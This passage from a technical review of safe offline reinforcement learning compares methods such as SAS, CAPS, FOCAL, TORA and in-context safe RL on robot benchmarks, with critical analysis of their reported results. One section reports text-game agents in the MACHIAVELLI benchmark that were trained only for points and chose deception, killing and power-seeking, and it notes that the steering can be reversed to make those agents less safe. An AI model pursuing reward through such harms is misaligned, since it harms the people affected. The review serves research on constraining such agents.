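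SAS barely changes the share of episodes that incur any cost. On PointGoal1, 87 percent of prompted episodes incur some cost, compared with 88 percent without a prompt, although Han and colleagues illustrate SAS with a run on that task in which the prompted robot reaches its goal without touching a hazard. SAS mostly reduces how much cost an episode accumulates, which helps in meeting a cost budget but is little help where a single collision is unacceptable.

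The paper describes random prompts as often having a higher cost than plain DT in half of the tasks, but its scores show this on only three of the 12.

### Settings that made little difference

Han and colleagues varied the other settings on the PointGoal1, PointPush2 and CarGoal1 tasks. Raising the number of imagined runs per loop from 5 to 100 made no significant difference overall but increased the cost on PointGoal1. Computing the energy over ten time steps instead of three gave the lowest cost on CarGoal1 and the highest on PointGoal1. Prompts of 3, 5 and 10 steps each gave the best results in some cases and the worst in others. Joining five prompts raised the cost. Larger networks showed no consistent trend.

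Han and colleagues take the lack of any trend with prompt length or the number of imagined runs as evidence that SAS is robust. Conveniently, an operator can use five imagined runs instead of 100. But the result fits poorly with the theory, because a Bayesian agent should learn more about which policy to follow from a longer prompt, and the best run in a larger pool should be better. It fits better with the random-prompt result, in which much of the benefit doesn't depend on what the prompt contains.

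Adding the algorithm's second loop lowered the cost on all three tasks, although the failure rate rose slightly on CarGoal1. In another test, SAS increased the reward of a DT whose training had stopped early, but its cost and failure rate were higher than those of a fully trained agent.

### Walking robots

The MuJoCo tests use D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. Rewards are on a scale where 100 is roughly expert level.

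| Robot and data | DT: reward | DT: failure rate | DT with SAS: reward | DT with SAS: failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, expert | 110.7 | 0.05 | 110.7 | 0.03 |
| Hopper, medium | 86.6 | 1.00 | 87.5 | 1.00 |
| Walker2d, expert | 107.7 | 0 | 107.7 | 0 |
| Walker2d, medium | 82.2 | 0.54 | 89.5 | 0.46 |
| Humanoid, expert | 98.5 | 0.20 | 103.5 | 0.10 |
| Humanoid, medium | 40.5 | 0.97 | 50.6 | 0.87 |

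SAS never increased the failure rate. If each rate comes from 60 episodes, as the paper's checklist indicates, the expert Hopper fell twice with SAS instead of three times, and the Humanoid fell six times instead of 12. The largest gain was on an additional Walker2d dataset made up of another agent's training history, where the failure rate dropped from 1.0 to 0.6 and the reward rose from 43.9 to 69.1.

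Familiarity is a more plausible stand-in for safety here than in the navigation tasks, because a robot that has strayed from the gaits in the logged data is probably losing its balance. However, the paper reports no random-prompt control for these robots.

### Agents trained to be safe

FISOR, introduced in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (2024), builds safety in during training. For each state, it estimates the worst violation the agent must still meet if it acts as safely as possible:

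$$V_h^*(s) = \min_{\pi}\ \max_{t}\ h(s_t).$$

Here $h$ is positive when a state breaks a rule and negative otherwise. This is the same min-max calculation as in an LDM, but it measures rule-breaking instead of unfamiliarity, so it needs cost labels. Where a safe future exists, training favors the actions with the highest reward among those predicted to be safe. Elsewhere, it favors the actions predicted to cause the least violation.

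Han and colleagues compare CDT with SAS against FISOR on six Point tasks and the eight Bullet tasks, and conclude that SAS generally gets more reward at a higher cost. But the FISOR paper contains no Point tasks. Five of the six Point scores listed for FISOR are identical to scores the FISOR paper gives for something else, such as CarGoal1 or the average over all of Safety Gymnasium, so they look like copying errors.

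The two papers also use different cost limits. SAS uses the benchmark's standard budgets, as does *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), while FISOR uses a limit of 10 in Safety Gymnasium and 5 elsewhere. A fairer comparison uses the six Car tasks that both papers tested, along with the Bullet tasks, and converts the scores to raw cost. Multiplying SAS's normalized cost by the smallest budget gives a lower bound on its raw cost.

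| Tasks | Agent | Average reward | Average normalized cost | Raw cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six Car tasks | FISOR | 0.16 | 0.53 | 5.3 |
| Six Car tasks | CDT with SAS | 0.36 | 0.87 | at least 17 |
| Eight Bullet tasks | FISOR | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Eight Bullet tasks | CDT with SAS | 0.34 | 0.37 | at least 3.7 |

On the Car tasks, SAS earns more than twice FISOR's reward but incurs more than three times its cost. On the Bullet tasks, FISOR earns more reward at a lower cost.

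*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) introduced FOCAL, a more recent alternative. FOCAL estimates future violations as FISOR does, but it replaces FISOR's diffusion model, which refines each action over several passes, with a decoder that produces an action in one pass. FOCAL stayed within the same strict limits used for FISOR on all 26 tasks tested. Its average reward was higher than FISOR's in Safety Gymnasium (0.47 against 0.33) and Bullet Safety Gym (0.54 against 0.39), and about the same in MetaDrive.

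FOCAL is also much faster than FISOR, taking 1.43 seconds to run 1,000 steps of the Walker2d velocity task, including the simulation, compared with about 18 seconds. Two older methods, CPQ and COptiDICE, took less than a second but exceeded the cost limit. Han and colleagues give no comparable timing for SAS, whose extra computation comes before the episode starts.

One part of FOCAL works with frozen weights. The decoder turns a random code into an action, and the agent draws this code from a narrower range when it estimates that a violation is near. On CarGoal1, fixed ranges gave costs of 1.36 to 1.63, while the adaptive range gave 0.80 with almost the same reward. Keswani and colleagues note that FOCAL cannot guarantee safety in every state, because its estimates of future violations depend on how well the data covers the boundary between safe and unsafe states.

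The policy-switching agent of Chemingui and colleagues also learns from cost labels. On the 12 main tasks, it averages about 0.16 for reward and 0.52 for cost, close to the scores from cloning only the safe runs. It appears safer than CDT with SAS but earns much less reward. But the two papers report different scores for the same CDT baseline, so differences in training or evaluation may explain part of the gap.

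### What the tests leave out

Han and colleagues justify SAS by pointing to differences between the training data and the real environment, but none of their tests includes such a difference. Liu and colleagues collected the DSRL data in the same simulated tasks that Han and colleagues used to evaluate SAS, and the D4RL data comes from the same robots used in the MuJoCo tests. The friction, the number of hazards and the robot's body all stayed the same between logging and deployment. The experiments test a different kind of distribution shift, in which a learned policy drifts away from the logged behavior.

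The choice of tasks also favors a method based on familiarity. Han and colleagues suggest that SAS succeeds because the expert runs in DSRL concentrate in safe regions, so regions with dense data have low cost. This is reasonable for the 12 main tasks, where an agent that clones all the runs only slightly exceeds the cost budget. They did not test SAS on the five velocity tasks in Safety Gymnasium, where such an agent incurs 3.7 to 13.1 times the budgeted cost. Speeding would be familiar behavior for an agent trained on those logs without cost labels, so a prompt that steers the agent toward familiar behavior could make it speed more.

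## Choosing and reweighting the frozen policy's actions

SAS changes the frozen policy's input, and its effect in the experiments was modest and hard to predict. Other methods work on the policy's output, by picking one of several proposed actions or changing their probabilities. They need a way to tell better actions from worse ones, such as a cost critic, a second policy or a classifier, and the accuracy of that extra part limits how safe the agent can be.

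### CAPS: filter by cost, then select by reward

Chemingui and colleagues call their head-switching method Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching (CAPS). They extract at least two policy heads from its reward critic $Q^r$ and cost critic $Q^c$. The reward head $\pi^r$ maximizes only reward, and the cautious head $\pi^c$ minimizes only cost. Optional intermediate heads maximize $Q^r - \lambda_k Q^c$ for various weights $\lambda_k$, but the main version has only the reward and cautious heads.

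At each step of deployment, every head proposes an action, and the program chooses among them:

1. Filter: keep each action $a$ for which $c_{<t} + Q^c_t(s_t,a) \le \kappa$, where $c_{<t}$ is the cost so far and $\kappa$ is the budget.
2. Select: of the actions that remain, take the one with the highest $Q^r$.
3. Fall back: if none remain, take the proposed action with the lowest $Q^c$.

$Q^c$ estimates the cost of taking an action now and then acting as cautiously as possible for the rest of the episode. A risky action can therefore pass even if the head that proposed it would soon exceed the budget by continuing in the same way. For example, a robot may drive fast now if it could still finish within budget by driving carefully from the next step on. An LDM also scores an action by the best future that can follow it, but the score is based on the least familiar step in that future instead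 of the total cost.

The selection step is cruder because $Q^r$ is estimated as if the agent will keep pursuing reward without restriction, which the filter may later prevent. The step can therefore choose a poor action, but only from those the filter permits.

At the fork, suppose one head proposes the short route, the other proposes the long one, and both critics are exact.

| Budget | Actions that pass | Route taken | Expected reward | Expected cost |
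|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | long | long | 6 | 0 |
| 0.6 | short and long | short | 10 | 0.5 |

Like SaFormer's critic, $Q^c$ averages over lucky and unlucky runs, so lucky short runs don't distort CAPS's choices. With a budget of 0.2, CAPS avoids more risk than it has to because it always chooses the same action in the same situation. The best policy within that budget mixes the routes and has a return of 7.6. With a budget of 0.6, half the runs still hit the hazard and end with a cost of 1 each, which is allowed because the budget limits only the average cost.

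### The safety theorem

Chemingui and colleagues prove a bound on expected cost under two assumptions. The symbol $V^c_t(s)$ denotes the lowest expected cost achievable from state $s$ at step $t$.

- Admissibility: the policy always takes an action with $Q^c_t(s,a) \le \max\{V^c_t(s),\ \kappa - c_{<t}\}$. The action either fits the remaining budget or is the most cautious one available.
- Limited variation: after any action, the possible next states differ in $V^c$ by at most $\varepsilon$.

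From any state, the expected future cost of such a policy is then at most

$$\max\{V^c_t(s),\ \kappa - c_{<t}\} + (T-t)\,\varepsilon .$$

CAPS meets the admissibility assumption if $Q^c$ is exact and one of its heads really does minimize cost.

The proof works backward from the last step, but the idea is easier to follow forward. If nothing is random and an action passes the filter, the cost so far, the cost of this step and the cost of the most cautious continuation add up to at most $\kappa$. After the step, the cautious head's next action passes the same test, so there is always a way to finish within the budget. When outcomes are random, the filter limits this total only on average over next states. The agent may land in a state where even the most cautious continuation costs up to $\varepsilon$ more than average, so each remaining step can add another $\varepsilon$.

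This extra term is needed even with perfect critics. Suppose the robot meets two forks in a row and CAPS has a budget of 0.6. At the first fork, the short route has an expected cost of 0.5, so CAPS allows it. If the robot avoids the hazard, its whole budget remains and it takes the short route again. If it hits the hazard, it has exceeded the budget and takes the long route at the second fork. The expected cost over both forks is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$, which exceeds the budget even though CAPS applied its rule correctly at each fork. With more forks, the expected cost approaches 1, because the robot keeps taking the short route until it hits a hazard.

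Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, use the same kind of filter and point out that subtracting actual costs from the budget enforces the limit only when the environment is deterministic. For random environments, they track a different quantity. For example, one could subtract 0.5 from the robot's budget for choosing the short route, whether or not it hits the hazard. The robot would then have 0.1 left at the second fork and would have to take the long route.

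For long tasks, $\varepsilon$ has to be tiny for the bound to be useful. Over 1,000 steps, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.02 adds 20 to the bound, which equals the tightest standard budget in Safety Gymnasium. Chemingui and colleagues say that $\varepsilon$ is small in most of the benchmark tasks, but they don't give a number.

### What exact cost estimates leave out

The theorem assumes that $Q^c$ is exact, but learning it accurately from logged data is the hard part of offline learning. Chemingui and colleagues note that allowing for bounded errors in $Q^c$ would be straightforward. If every estimate is off by at most $e$, repeating their argument adds at most $2e$ per step to the bound, so an error of 0.01 could add 20 over 1,000 steps. But where the logs are thin, there may be no limit on $e$. If a head proposed the third route at the fork, the critic's estimate of its cost would be a guess, and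 an estimate of zero would pass under any budget.

The filter also tends to accept actions whose cost the critic underestimates and reject those whose cost it overestimates. Underestimates, which are the dangerous errors, are therefore more common among the accepted actions than among all the actions the filter checks.

The cautious head may not actually minimize cost either. In CAPS, the heads share most of one network, which generally improves their combined performance but makes them more alike. Chemingui and colleagues tested two versions. One uses implicit Q-learning (IQL), which estimates values only from logged actions. The other, SAC+BC, combines a standard trial-and-error algorithm with a term that keeps the policy close to logged actions. On CarGoal1, sharing raised the cautious head's cost from about 10 to 15 with IQL and from near zero to about 20 with SAC+BC. Reward also rose,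 which Chemingui and colleagues welcome, but the theorem relies on the cautious head when the budget runs low.

### How well CAPS keeps to its budget

The IQL version of CAPS stayed within budget on 34 of the 38 DSRL tasks, and the SAC+BC version on 30. Chemingui and colleagues count 19 for CDT, but their table shows 18. CDT exceeded the budget by 3 percent or less in four of its failures. The averages below are for the IQL version.

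| Simulator | CDT: reward | CDT: cost | CAPS: reward | CAPS: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gymnasium | 0.54 | 1.66 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Bullet Safety Gym | 0.67 | 1.09 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| MetaDrive | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.51 |

In the first two simulators, CAPS does only slightly better than the benchmark's agent that cloned the safe runs, but in MetaDrive it earns twice that agent's reward. CAPS also has the advantage of handling every budget with one trained network.

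Counting each budget separately changes the results. In each pair, the smaller number is the budget for Bullet Safety Gym and MetaDrive, and the larger is the budget for Safety Gymnasium.

| Budgets | CAPS (IQL) | CAPS (SAC+BC) | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 10 | 18 of 38 | 15 of 38 | 11 of 38 |
| 10 and 20 | 28 of 38 | 24 of 38 | 16 of 38 |
| 15 and 30 | 31 of 38 | 29 of 38 | 19 of 38 |
| 20 and 40 | 33 of 38 | 32 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
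| 40 and 80 | 33 of 38 | 35 of 38 | 25 of 38 |

The second row uses the benchmark's tightest standard budgets. CAPS meets them on 28 tasks, so at least six of its 34 passes depend on averaging in results from looser budgets. With budgets half as large, it fails on more than half the tasks. The comparison with CDT is a little unfair at the nonstandard budgets because CDT also needs a target return, and Chemingui and colleagues had to guess suitable values.

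An outside test gave a similar result. In *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set a cost limit of 10 on every task. CAPS stayed within the limit on 21 tasks, CDT on 16, and their own method, a planner that takes the limit as input, on 36. They designed their method to avoid learned cost predictors because the predictions correlated only weakly with the true total cost on several DSRL tasks. Those predictors read partly noised trajectories, which is harder than what CAPS's critic has to do, so the finding suggests the critic may have a similar weakness but doesn't test it directly.

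CAPS can also be too cautious. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that CAPS stayed safe on six of eight tasks but earned a reward of only 0.07 on BallRun, while the paper's own method earned 0.25.

Using more heads did not help much. By a count of the full results, the IQL version stayed within budget on 34 tasks with two heads, 35 with four and 32 with eight.

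Chemingui and colleagues also tried replacing the critics with estimates from off-policy evaluation, which uses the logs to estimate how a particular policy would perform. They trained separate reward and cost estimates for each head. The agent remained safe but earned much less reward, because the new cost estimates often put every action over the limit and triggered the fallback. When they replaced only the reward estimates, the agent did about as well as the original.

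They suspect estimation errors, which matter more for cost than for reward because the filter compares cost with a fixed limit, while selection only requires ranking the actions correctly by reward. Another, simpler reason may be that the new estimate for the reward head includes the cost of following that head until the end of the episode, and the true cost of doing so would often exceed the budget. The original critic instead estimates the cost if the agent turns cautious after one step. Even with perfect off-policy evaluation, the filter would then reject many actions that CAPS could safely use.

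### Multiplying the frozen policy by a second one

An operator who has only a finished policy, and so can't use CAPS, can train a second policy for the new goal and combine the two. In a product of experts, the program multiplies their probabilities and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Hossain and colleagues write this as

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s,g) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)^{\alpha}\,\rho(a \mid s,g)^{1-\alpha}}{\sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s)^{\alpha}\,\rho(a' \mid s,g)^{1-\alpha}} ,$$

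where $\pi$ is the frozen policy, $\rho$ is the second policy and $g$ is the new goal. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 gives back the frozen policy, and lower values give the second policy more influence.

At the fork, the frozen policy takes the short route 60 percent of the time and the long route 40 percent. Suppose a more cautious second policy takes the short route 10 percent of the time and the long route 90 percent. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the short route gets $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.1} = 0.245$ and the long route gets $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.9} = 0.6$. After rescaling these values to sum to 1, the robot takes the short route 29 percent of the time, for an expected cost of 0.145. It never takes the third route, whatever probability the second policy gives it, because the frozen policy gives it a probability of zero.

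An $\alpha$ of about 0.69 would reduce the short route's share to 40 percent and use up a budget of exactly 0.20. But the formula doesn't include cost, so the operator would need to get each route's cost from another source to find that value.

For continuous actions, each policy usually outputs a Gaussian, or bell curve, with a mean and a variance. The product is also Gaussian. Its mean for each dimension of the action is

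$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \frac{\alpha\,\mu_\pi/\sigma_\pi^2 + (1-\alpha)\,\mu_\rho/\sigma_\rho^2}{\alpha/\sigma_\pi^2 + (1-\alpha)/\sigma_\rho^2} .$$

Each policy affects the product's mean in proportion to its precision, which is one divided by its variance. If the frozen policy has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the second policy has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, an equally weighted product has a mean of about 0.01, so the second policy hardly changes the action. If both standard deviations are 0.1, the mean is 0.5, whether or not the second policy's low standard deviation is justified.

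Many researchers adapt policies by adding a penalty for departing from the original. They measure the departure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi'}\big[-\log \rho(a \mid s,g)\big] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi).$$

Hossain and colleagues show that for Gaussian policies, this gives the same mean action as the product when $\beta = \alpha/(1-\alpha)$. An equally weighted product ($\alpha = 0.5$) corresponds to a penalty of 1, and $\alpha = 0.9$ to a penalty of 9. The two results differ only in how widely the actions spread around the mean. If the agent always takes the mean action, as it did in their experiments, an operator gains nothing by trying both.

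The guarantee that the agent never takes an action the frozen policy rules out applies only when the set of actions is finite. A Gaussian policy gives every action some probability, so it rules out nothing. Even with a finite set, the guarantee doesn't exclude the hazardous short route.

### What happened when the goal changed

Hossain and colleagues tested the product on simulated walking and running robots from D4RL. They trained the frozen policy by behavior cloning, then changed the reward weights for forward speed, low motor effort and staying upright. These tests changed what the robot should achieve, but none included a safety cost or a budget.

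Across 12 cases (four datasets with three goals each), combining policies helped in four, made no clear difference in five and hurt in three. The gains ranged from 55 to 144 points of return. The losses were 291, 878 and 2,030 points, all when the new goal put most weight on speed. These figures compare the frozen policy with the best of several combination methods and strengths, chosen after seeing the results, so an operator who had to choose in advance would probably do worse.

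The product of the two policies looked best when the second policy was bad. The table gives average returns, and the frozen policy's average return on its own was 1,410.5. The simple mix averages the two policies' means and spreads.

| Second policy | Used alone | Simple mix | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 86.3 | 164.2 | 1,499.8 |
| Noise added to its weights | 193.8 | 362.0 | 639.6 |
| Undertrained | 200.4 | 753.3 | 1,110.0 |

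Hossain and colleagues call this graceful degradation. They argue that a bad second policy has high uncertainty, and so low precision, which means it has little effect on the product. This explanation fits the random policy well but the noisy one less well, since the product with the noisy policy lost more than half the frozen policy's return. Perhaps the noise made that policy wrong without raising its uncertainty.

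Adding the random policy, which has no information about the new goal, raised the average return by 89 points. The increase may be due to chance or to a useful damping of the robot's movements. Either way, the earlier gains of 55 to 144 points are weak evidence that a trained second policy steered the robot toward its new goal.

The results got worse with better frozen policies. Hossain and colleagues tried nine cases whose data included expert behavior and report that the product hurt all nine at every setting of $\alpha$. Their table shows all nine hurt only at $\alpha = 0.9$ and eight hurt at each other setting, which hardly changes the conclusion. In one case, the frozen walker scored 4,920 on the speed goal, while the product scored 78 even at $\alpha = 0.9$.

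The description of $\alpha = 0.9$ as 90 percent frozen is misleading. If the second policy's standard deviation is a tenth of the frozen policy's, its precision is 100 times as high, and the second policy supplies 92 percent of the mean action. An operator should therefore limit the KL divergence between the combined policy and the frozen one instead of relying on $\alpha$. Hossain and colleagues tested such a rule and found that it usually came close to the best setting.

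The frozen policy's competence also limits what steering can achieve. In two maze tasks, the cloned policy reached the goal in none of 125 episodes per maze, and no steering method did better. Hossain and colleagues conclude that the frozen policy's competence matters more than the choice of $\alpha$. Steering adds little to a policy that is already near its best, and it can't give a poor policy the skills it lacks.

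They also tried nudging the frozen policy's action in whatever direction a learned critic predicted would improve it. This beat the frozen policy in three of the 12 original cases but scored more than 100 points below it in seven. The critic was accurate near logged actions, but following its slope could move the action away from them. CAPS reduces this risk by using its critics only to compare actions that its trained heads propose.

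### Test-time policy shaping in text games

Harm in a text game is easier to label than to express as a physical quantity. The MACHIAVELLI benchmark contains 134 choose-your-own-adventure games, annotated to mark choices that involve deception, killing, seeking power and other harms. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues used it in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* to steer agents that had learned only to score points.

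Their agents learned by playing, so this is not offline reinforcement learning, but the steering leaves the agents' weights alone. The extended version of *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) gives 50,000 training steps for each game. Mujtaba and colleagues trained language-model classifiers on other games to predict whether a choice involves a given harm. The classifiers were right 89 percent of the time on average and caught 90 percent of harmful choices. At each decision, the program turns their scores into probabilities that favor harmless choices and averages these with the agent's own:

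$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{agent}}(a) + \alpha\,P_{\text{classifier}}(a).$$

Here a higher $\alpha$ means more steering, the reverse of its role in the product of experts. An average also behaves differently from a product when the two parts disagree. At the fork, combining the frozen policy equally with two possible second policies gives the following:

| Second policy (short / long / third) | Method | Short | Long | Third |
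|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 90% / 0% | product | 29% | 71% | 0% |
| 10% / 90% / 0% | average | 35% | 65% | 0% |
| 5% / 45% / 50% | product | 29% | 71% | 0% |
| 5% / 45% / 50% | average | 32.5% | 42.5% | 25% |

When the two policies' probabilities are multiplied, a probability near zero from either policy is enough to rule out an action. This isn't true of an equal average, so even if the classifier gave a 100% probability that a choice meant killing someone, the agent would still make that choice half as often as before.

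Mujtaba and colleagues tested ten games. They scale harm so that an agent choosing at random scores 100.

| Agent | Points | Ethical violations | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for points only | 29.7 | 162 | 164 |
| Steered, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 15.6 | 100 | 96 |
| Steered, $\alpha = 1$ | 11.9 | 95 | 88 |
| Trained with a penalty for predicted harm | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |

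At $\alpha = 0.5$, steering reduced violations by 62 points and power-seeking by 67 points, but the agent lost nearly half its game points. In these games, training the agent with a harm penalty, which changes its weights, left only slightly more violations and kept 93 percent of its game points.

The steered agent's total of 100 violations is also the same as that of random choices. Diluting a ruthless agent with almost anything would bring it closer to random, but the main comparison doesn't include the natural control, which would be to mix the trained agent with random choices. There is some evidence that the classifiers do more than dilute. Each steered agent targeted one kind of harm, and at $\alpha = 0.5$ the targeted score for deception fell from 142 to 79, well below the random level. The targeted score for killing fell only to 101. When the classifier alone chose the actions, the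 killing score fell to 50, but the agent no longer pursued points at all.

Reducing one harm sometimes increased another. When killing and physical harm fell, deception and spying tended to rise, and vice versa, probably because lying is often the alternative to violence in these games. An operator who monitors only the targeted harm would miss the increase in others.

Mujtaba and colleagues also steered in the opposite direction, raising the violations of agents trained with a harm penalty, in some categories nearly to the level of agents trained only for points. They see this flexibility as useful for correcting a mistaken constraint, but it also means that someone who controls the steering can make a safe policy unsafe without changing its weights.

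### Values from a language model

Classifiers like these need labeled examples of harm. Li, Mustafa and colleagues, in *Inference-Time Value Alignment in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, get the training signal from a language model instead. The model plays the text games under a prompt to score points or a prompt to act morally, and its recorded games become the offline data. The researchers train one policy for each objective from comparisons between trajectories. The user then sets mixing weights $w_i$ that add up to 1, and the agent follows

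$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_i w_i\,\pi_i(a \mid s).$$

They report detailed results for one game, *Undercover Agent*, in which the language model also played under both kinds of prompt.

| Player | Game score | Violations | Harm to others' well-being | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, no ethical prompt | 26.6 | 106.5 | 120.7 | 103.8 |
| Language model, ethical prompt | 24.9 | 90.8 | 77.3 | 83.9 |
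| Policy trained for reward | 27.4 | 105.9 | 122.2 | 100.0 |
| Policy trained for ethics | 18.0 | 84.4 | 90.9 | 83.8 |

The policies learned recognizably different behavior from the recorded games without explicit reward or ethical labels, and Li and colleagues found that changing the policies' relative weights shifted the agent's behavior between the two. However, the ethics policy greatly reduced the score. The language model with an ethical prompt scored 7 points more and did less harm to others' well-being, but committed slightly more violations. If that model is available at deployment, it may be the better player.

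Mixing policies can reach compromises that CAPS can't. If one policy always takes the short route and the other always takes the long one, weights of 0.4 and 0.6 give the best possible policy for a budget of 0.20. Over many steps, however, a mixture of two safe policies can be unsafe. For example, one policy may get a robot across a road safely by going fast and another by waiting at the curb, but a robot that picks between the two policies at every step may stop in the middle of the road.

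### TORA: combining whole plans

Choosing among whole plans avoids some of this step-by-step inconsistency. *TORA* (Li, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) does this with diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in small steps until a plausible sequence of future states remains. A separate network computes the actions that lead from one state to the next.

They first train one planner on all the logged data. They then fine-tune a copy for each objective, using pairs of logged segments and a label for which one did better on that objective. At deployment, the program runs every copy on the same noisy plan and adds up their noise estimates with the user's weights:

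$$\epsilon(\tau) = \sum_i w_i\,\epsilon_i(\tau).$$

This turns out to be a product of experts over whole plans. A diffusion model's noise estimate indicates, up to scale, the direction in which a plan becomes more probable, and adding such directions amounts to multiplying probabilities:

$$p(\tau) \propto \prod_i p_i(\tau)^{w_i}.$$

The identity is exact for finished plans, but the program applies it to partly noised plans, where it is only approximate. An operator can add a new objective by training one more copy, without changing the others.

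Li and colleagues evaluated 501 settings of the preference weights on four simulated robots with two competing objectives. They scored the results by hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible outcomes the tradeoffs match or beat. TORA outscored the other methods trained without preference weights on three robots and roughly matched the best of them on the fourth, Swimmer. Its largest lead was on Ant, where it scored 6.21 million against 5.52 million.

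For safety, they treated reward and low cost as the two objectives and tested six Bullet Safety Gym tasks.

| Task | Reward | Normalized cost |
|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| CarRun | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| DroneRun | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| BallCircle | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| CarCircle | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| DroneCircle | 0.16 | 0.76 |

TORA stayed within budget on all six, while CDT did so on only one in the same comparison. But Li and colleagues chose the weights for each task by running many combinations and keeping the safe one with the highest reward. An operator who can't experiment can't choose weights this way, and picking the best of many results also makes the final scores higher than a fresh test would show. OASIS, which generates safer training data and then trains a new policy on it, also stayed within budget on all six and earned a higher average reward (0.55 against TORA's 0.46). Li and colleagues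 say TORA has difficulty with very random environments, discrete actions and noisy data.

TORA's weights also don't set a limit on cost, as a budget does. *Pluralistic AI Alignment Requires Inference-Time Multi-Objective Control* distinguishes objectives that people may trade off against each other from constraints that should stay non-negotiable. TORA treats cost as an objective to trade off. On DroneRun, a weight of 0.9 on low cost gave a cost of zero, but an operator can't tell from that weight what cost to expect on another task. CAPS takes a limit in units of cost and becomes more cautious as the running total approaches it, whereas TORA's weights stay the same however much cost the agent has already incurred.

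## Adapting to costs observed during deployment

CAPS becomes more cautious as costs accumulate within an episode, but it carries nothing over to the next. If its cost critic misjudges a hazard, the agent can therefore run into that hazard in every episode. Other agents, also with fixed weights, use a longer memory to retain what they observed in earlier episodes. One recent method also applies a penalty that rises after high-cost episodes.

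### Learning from a growing history

An in-context reinforcement-learning agent improves over several episodes with fixed weights because its policy's input includes its growing history. Unlike the prompts in SAS, this history is real experience. If the agent found the goal in the northeast corner in its third episode, it can go straight there in the fourth because the third episode is still in its input.

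Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained such agents from logged data. They ran an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm on many separate tasks and logged all its episodes, from the start of training to the end. Then they trained a transformer to predict each action from the history of several episodes. Because the logged agent kept improving, the transformer can predict its next action well only by inferring what a slightly better agent would do. On a new task, the transformer predicts its next action from its own history in the same way, so its performance improves.

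This works only if the logs show an agent improving over time. When Laskin and colleagues trained the same network only on expert runs, it did poorly on a simple gambling task. They suggest this is because expert runs contain no improvement to imitate.

Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, added a cost budget $\delta$. If $G(\tau_k)$ is the return of episode $k$ on a new task and $G_c(\tau_k)$ is its cost, the goal is

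$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K} G(\tau_k)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[G_c(\tau_k)\big] \le \delta \ \text{ for every episode } k .$$

The weights $\theta$ are fixed before the first episode. The limit is still on expected cost, and it applies even in the first episode, when the agent has no experience of the new task.

### SCARED and unfamiliar tasks

Most of the experiments in earlier sections tested agents on the tasks that had produced their training data. Moeini and colleagues tested agents on unfamiliar tasks. In one, the agent moves through a 9-by-9 grid with 25 obstacles and can see neither the obstacles nor the goal. Both tend to be near the center during training and near the edge during testing. The center is about 17 times more likely to be drawn than a corner square in training, and the reverse is true in testing. Two navigation tasks, for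 a point robot and a car, use the same shift from center to edge, with the robots' distance sensors switched off. In two running tasks, for the simulated robots HalfCheetah and Ant, cost depends on a speed limit that differs from those in training.

The SCARED method trains an agent to earn reward while penalizing predicted cost in episodes that exceed the cost budget. On the test tasks, the agent's return rose and its cost fell over successive episodes in all five environments. When the operator raised the budget, the agent earned more reward, and its highest-cost episodes stayed close to that budget. Two comparison methods that update their weights on each new task did not reduce cost in this way.

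SCARED learns by trial and error in the training tasks, taking about a million steps in the grid world, and its weights are frozen only afterwards. The results are good evidence that a frozen agent can use its history to become safer on an unfamiliar task, but they don't show that logged data is enough to train such an agent.

Safe Algorithm Distillation (Safe AD), the offline method in the comparison, did much worse. It imitates the learning histories of a safe reinforcement-learning algorithm and, like CDT, takes a target return and a remaining cost budget as inputs. It adapted reasonably well in the grid world, but in Ant its cost rose and its return fell over successive episodes. One likely reason is that all its histories outside the grid world came from training runs with a cost limit of zero, so it could not learn from them how behavior should change with the budget.

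### A teacher that searches within its budget

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) replaced those histories with ones from a purpose-built teacher. The teacher is not given the locations of the goal or the hazards. It searches until it receives its first reward (or, in the running tasks, its first cost), and then an expert policy makes the best use of what the search found within the remaining budget.

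In the grid world, now 13 by 13 with 50 obstacles, the teacher tries a new move with probability $0.1 + 0.9\,B/B_{\max}$, where $B$ is the remaining budget and $B_{\max} = 15$ is the largest starting budget. Otherwise it waits, though never more than twice in a row. With a remaining budget of 15 it always explores, and with a budget of 1 it explores 16 percent of the time. It never repeats a move that incurred a cost. In the running tasks, the teacher speeds up every 25 steps until it breaks the hidden limit, then slows down again.

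The starting budget varies between histories. When Kwon and colleagues gave every history the largest budget, Safe AD's final return in the grid world fell by 0.167 and its average cost rose by about 0.8. In the other environments, varying the budget produced higher returns than always using the largest one, but it raised cost in some and lowered it in others.

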